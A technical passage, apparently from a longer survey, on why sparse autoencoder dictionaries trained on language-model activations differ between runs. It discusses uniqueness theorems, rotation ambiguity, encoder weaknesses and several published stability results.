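| Flat SAE, Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | starting weights | encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% of atoms |
| Flat SAE, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | starting weights | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% average reappearance |
| WriteSAE, Qwen3.5-0.8B (Young) | starting weights and data split | cosine above 0.9 | under 1% of atoms |
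| Bilinear autoencoder, Qwen3.5-0.8B (Dooms and colleagues) | sparsity penalty | similarity of matched atoms | 15–50% |

These numbers do not show that matched dictionaries are less stable than flat ones, because the models, data and measures all differ. A fair test would train flat and rank-one dictionaries on the same memories with the same seeds and compare them at several thresholds.

### Are there too many atoms for uniqueness?

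We can check whether WriteSAE has more atoms than the uniqueness theorems allow by applying the theorems to the dictionary for head 4 of layer 9. This calculation is ours, not Young's. The memories at N tokens form an N×128×128 array. Of the 2,048 atoms, 1,732 are never active, so the data cannot determine them and we can exclude them.

Let R be the number of remaining atoms. Their keys and values have 128 entries, so these two factors have Kruskal ranks of at most 128. The coefficients contribute at most R, which they reach if no atom's list of coefficients is a weighted sum of the others. Kruskal's condition then becomes

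R + 128 + 128 ≥ 2R + 2, or R ≤ 254.

The 316 active atoms exceed this limit by 62, and the full dictionary of 2,048 atoms is about eight times the limit. But Kruskal's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so exceeding the limit doesn't rule out a unique decomposition. The generic bound is much higher, at 16,129 atoms. The active atoms are about 2% of that bound, and the full dictionary would be about 13% even if every atom were active.

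The theorem for sparse codes gives no useful guarantee here. With 316 atoms and 32 active at a time, even its smaller requirement, which assumes random coefficients, is about 10⁴⁵ memories, far more than any dataset could supply. The generic bound requires only as many memories as atoms. The number of atoms therefore does not explain why the runs disagree, unless the trained atoms have one of the special arrangements that the bound excludes.

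### Why the fit cannot be exact

The generic bound would settle the question if WriteSAE reproduced the memories exactly, but its codes are too sparse to do so. A sum of 32 rank-one atoms has rank at most 32, while a memory that has accumulated writes from hundreds of tokens generally has rank 128, even if a few singular components dominate it.

Adding enough atoms to make the decomposition exact would not make it unique. The memories in a large training set probably span all 16,384 dimensions of the space of 128×128 matrices. If they do, an exact decomposition needs at least 16,384 atoms, which is above the generic bound for uniqueness. Any 16,384 linearly independent rank-one matrices could then serve as the atoms.

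The theorem does apply to each run's own reconstruction, which is an array built from 316 outer products. Generically, no other 316 outer products produce the same array, so two runs with different atoms must have approximated the memories differently. The two approximations could still be very close, because when coefficients are nearly parallel, a tiny difference in the array can correspond to a large difference in the atoms.

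Surplus atoms may add to the disagreement, because when several atoms cover one pattern, each run can divide it among them differently. Young reports that the covariance of the memories has an effective rank of about 70, which means roughly that 70 directions carry most of the variance. Superposition allows more atoms than directions, so 316 atoms are not necessarily too many.

A somewhat closer fit does not necessarily make runs agree more. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the number of active atoms from 32 to 80 increased the explained variance from 86% to 90%, but also increased the share of unstable atoms from 5% to 12%. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients were much more stable. One of them explained 86% of the variance with only 0.6% unstable atoms, though it needed 91 active atoms to match TopK's fit with 32. The uniqueness theorems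 cover the case where the error approaches zero, and at ordinary error levels other properties of the dictionary evidently matter more.

### Shared spaces and correlated features

The bilinear autoencoders have a simpler source of ambiguity. Write each atom as a long row vector and stack the rows into a matrix W. The reconstruction is then X̂ = WᵀWX. For any rotation Q,

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW,

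so the rotated atoms give exactly the same reconstruction. In the quadratic version, which accepts any symmetric matrix as an atom, only the sparsity penalty distinguishes W from QW. Changing the penalty can therefore change the atoms while leaving the space they span almost untouched, which fits the results of Dooms and colleagues.

Atoms of restricted rank should be more stable, because a rotation would usually raise their rank. For activations with 1,024 entries, the dimension count behind the generic bound gives a limit of more than 520,000 atoms, whether each atom squares one projection or multiplies two. Dictionaries of 8,192 such atoms are well below this limit, so two generic ones that spanned exactly the same space would have to contain the same atoms. With a similarity of only 90%, the atoms can still differ. Making each atom a sparse mixture of rank-one matrices did not stabilize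 the atoms either, since these composite atoms varied especially strongly.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in flat SAEs. The unstable atoms of one run spanned a space that also accounted well for the unstable atoms of other runs. The effective rank of this space was 59–65% of the activation's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. The space is still very broad, and part of the difference could be due to there being fewer unstable atoms.

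Their synthetic experiment isolates the mechanism better. They generated 32-dimensional activations by adding eight directions at a time from a list of 100. Eighty of these directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a typical direction from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 violate the condition of the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes.

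Rank-one atoms can have the same problem, because the rank-one form cannot separate atoms that share a key. Jiang and colleagues often found that a single direction dominates a head's queries, keys or values in recurrent models. When that direction dominates the keys, many writes have nearly the same key.

### Local optima and weak encoders

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the training problem, which is non-convex and has many local optima. Longer training increased the overlap in their experiments. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to ten billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. Too little training is therefore not the whole explanation, and more training would not help a run stuck in a local optimum.

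Data with known features can separate poor training from true ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues generated activations as exact sums of 40 directions from a list of 4,096 random ones in 768 dimensions. In theory, enough of this data determines the dictionary. Yet ordinary TopK SAEs from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.61 between matched atoms. The comparison was unfavourable to them because the true coefficients could be negative and TopK allows only positive ones. Keeping the largest coefficients by absolute value raised the similarity to 0.94. Adding an encoder that corrects its code over five steps,

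z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b)), where S is another learned matrix,

and a penalty on overlapping atoms raised it to 0.999. On this data, the decoder could represent the right answer all along, and the simple encoder was the main obstacle.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode, and gives a small example of how its encoder can fail. Three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). Projecting it back onto the directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third is missed. Cui and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique and recovers the true features if these are extremely sparse, which in effect means that at most one is active at a time. The dictionaries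 here are far from meeting that condition, since they use 32 or more atoms at once.

### Can theory and training make dictionaries agree?

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs agree approximately under conditions that are less strict than exact reconstruction. Their main condition is that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z that uses only the atoms active in one or both of two randomly chosen activations. Atoms that appear together must therefore be nearly perpendicular. Atoms must also occur in varied combinations, and their coefficients must vary. The dictionaries and codes of two such SAEs then differ by amounts that shrink to zero with the reconstruction error.

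They used the penalty on overlapping atoms to bring SAEs closer to this condition. On Pythia-160M, the results were less encouraging than on synthetic data:

| SAE | Synthetic data, cosine | Pythia, cosine | Pythia, overlap of active atoms | Pythia, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Also penalizes overlapping atoms | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
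| Also uses the five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The overlap of active atoms is the number of atoms active in both runs for an input, divided by the number active in at least one. Allowing negative coefficients improved both measures of agreement. The five-step encoder had the lowest error but the worst agreement, and was also the least stable on the vision model DINOv2.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main remaining barrier, but the result is equally consistent with no exact sparse code existing. The error was 0.001 on the synthetic data but 0.148 on Pythia, so the theorem's guarantee may be too loose for Pythia. Comparing the final losses of separate runs would help distinguish these explanations. If runs with different atoms had almost equal losses, the data would give little reason to prefer one dictionary over another, and a better optimizer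 would help little.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K true atoms, and that the data contain every combination of K atoms in enough variety. They prove that no exact dictionary can then use fewer than K atoms per activation, and that any exact dictionary with fewer atoms in total than the true set must use at least 2K atoms for some activations.

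Their second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to contain all true atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of activations that use atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common. A nearly optimal dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. If, say, the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the dictionary doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered but halves their share of the dictionary. Larger SAEs can thus share more atoms in total even as the percentage they share falls, as it did for Paulo and Belrose.

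Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their atoms, while PCA directions matched in at most 15% of cases. The theorem does not give a value for C, so it does not predict these percentages. The results support the claim that SAEs share a core of frequent features, but they do not support the claim that everything else has an exact sparse code.

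They also suggest that some instability comes from allowing too few active atoms. An atom for words starting with "a" disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones, but it did not disappear when the smaller dictionaries could use more atoms at once. However, Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that TopK SAEs trained from separate seeds agreed less when they used more active atoms. The best number of active atoms for recovering broad features may therefore differ from the best number for making whole dictionaries reproducible.

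In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a code with at most K active atoms is unique if the largest overlap between any two atoms is below 1/(2K − 1). They report that 99.8% of their atoms satisfy this condition, compared with 68.2% of ordinary SAE features and 0.5% of neurons. But the theorem takes the dictionary as given, so it does not show that another training run would find the same one. The percentages measure overlap within a dictionary, so they do not show whether runs agree either.

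The condition is also very strict. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.033 or more in absolute value. The condition can therefore hold for at most 15 active atoms, fewer than the 40 that Nelson and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with a modified inner product, under which the squared lengths of the atoms add up to the number of dimensions. When atoms outnumber dimensions, they cannot all have length one, so this measure understates their overlap unless one corrects for length.

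Besides encouraging sparsity, a training method can restrict where atoms may lie. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. This constraint made SAEs on vision models more stable, but it may also exclude the true features. For example, if two features always occur together in proportions between 1:2 and 2:1, no such average points along either feature alone.

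Gerasimov and colleagues left the atoms unrestricted, pooled them from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training, the resulting SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Further training made some of its atoms less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions still help reconstruction. The same procedure would work for rank-one atoms if enough of them recur to fill a dictionary.
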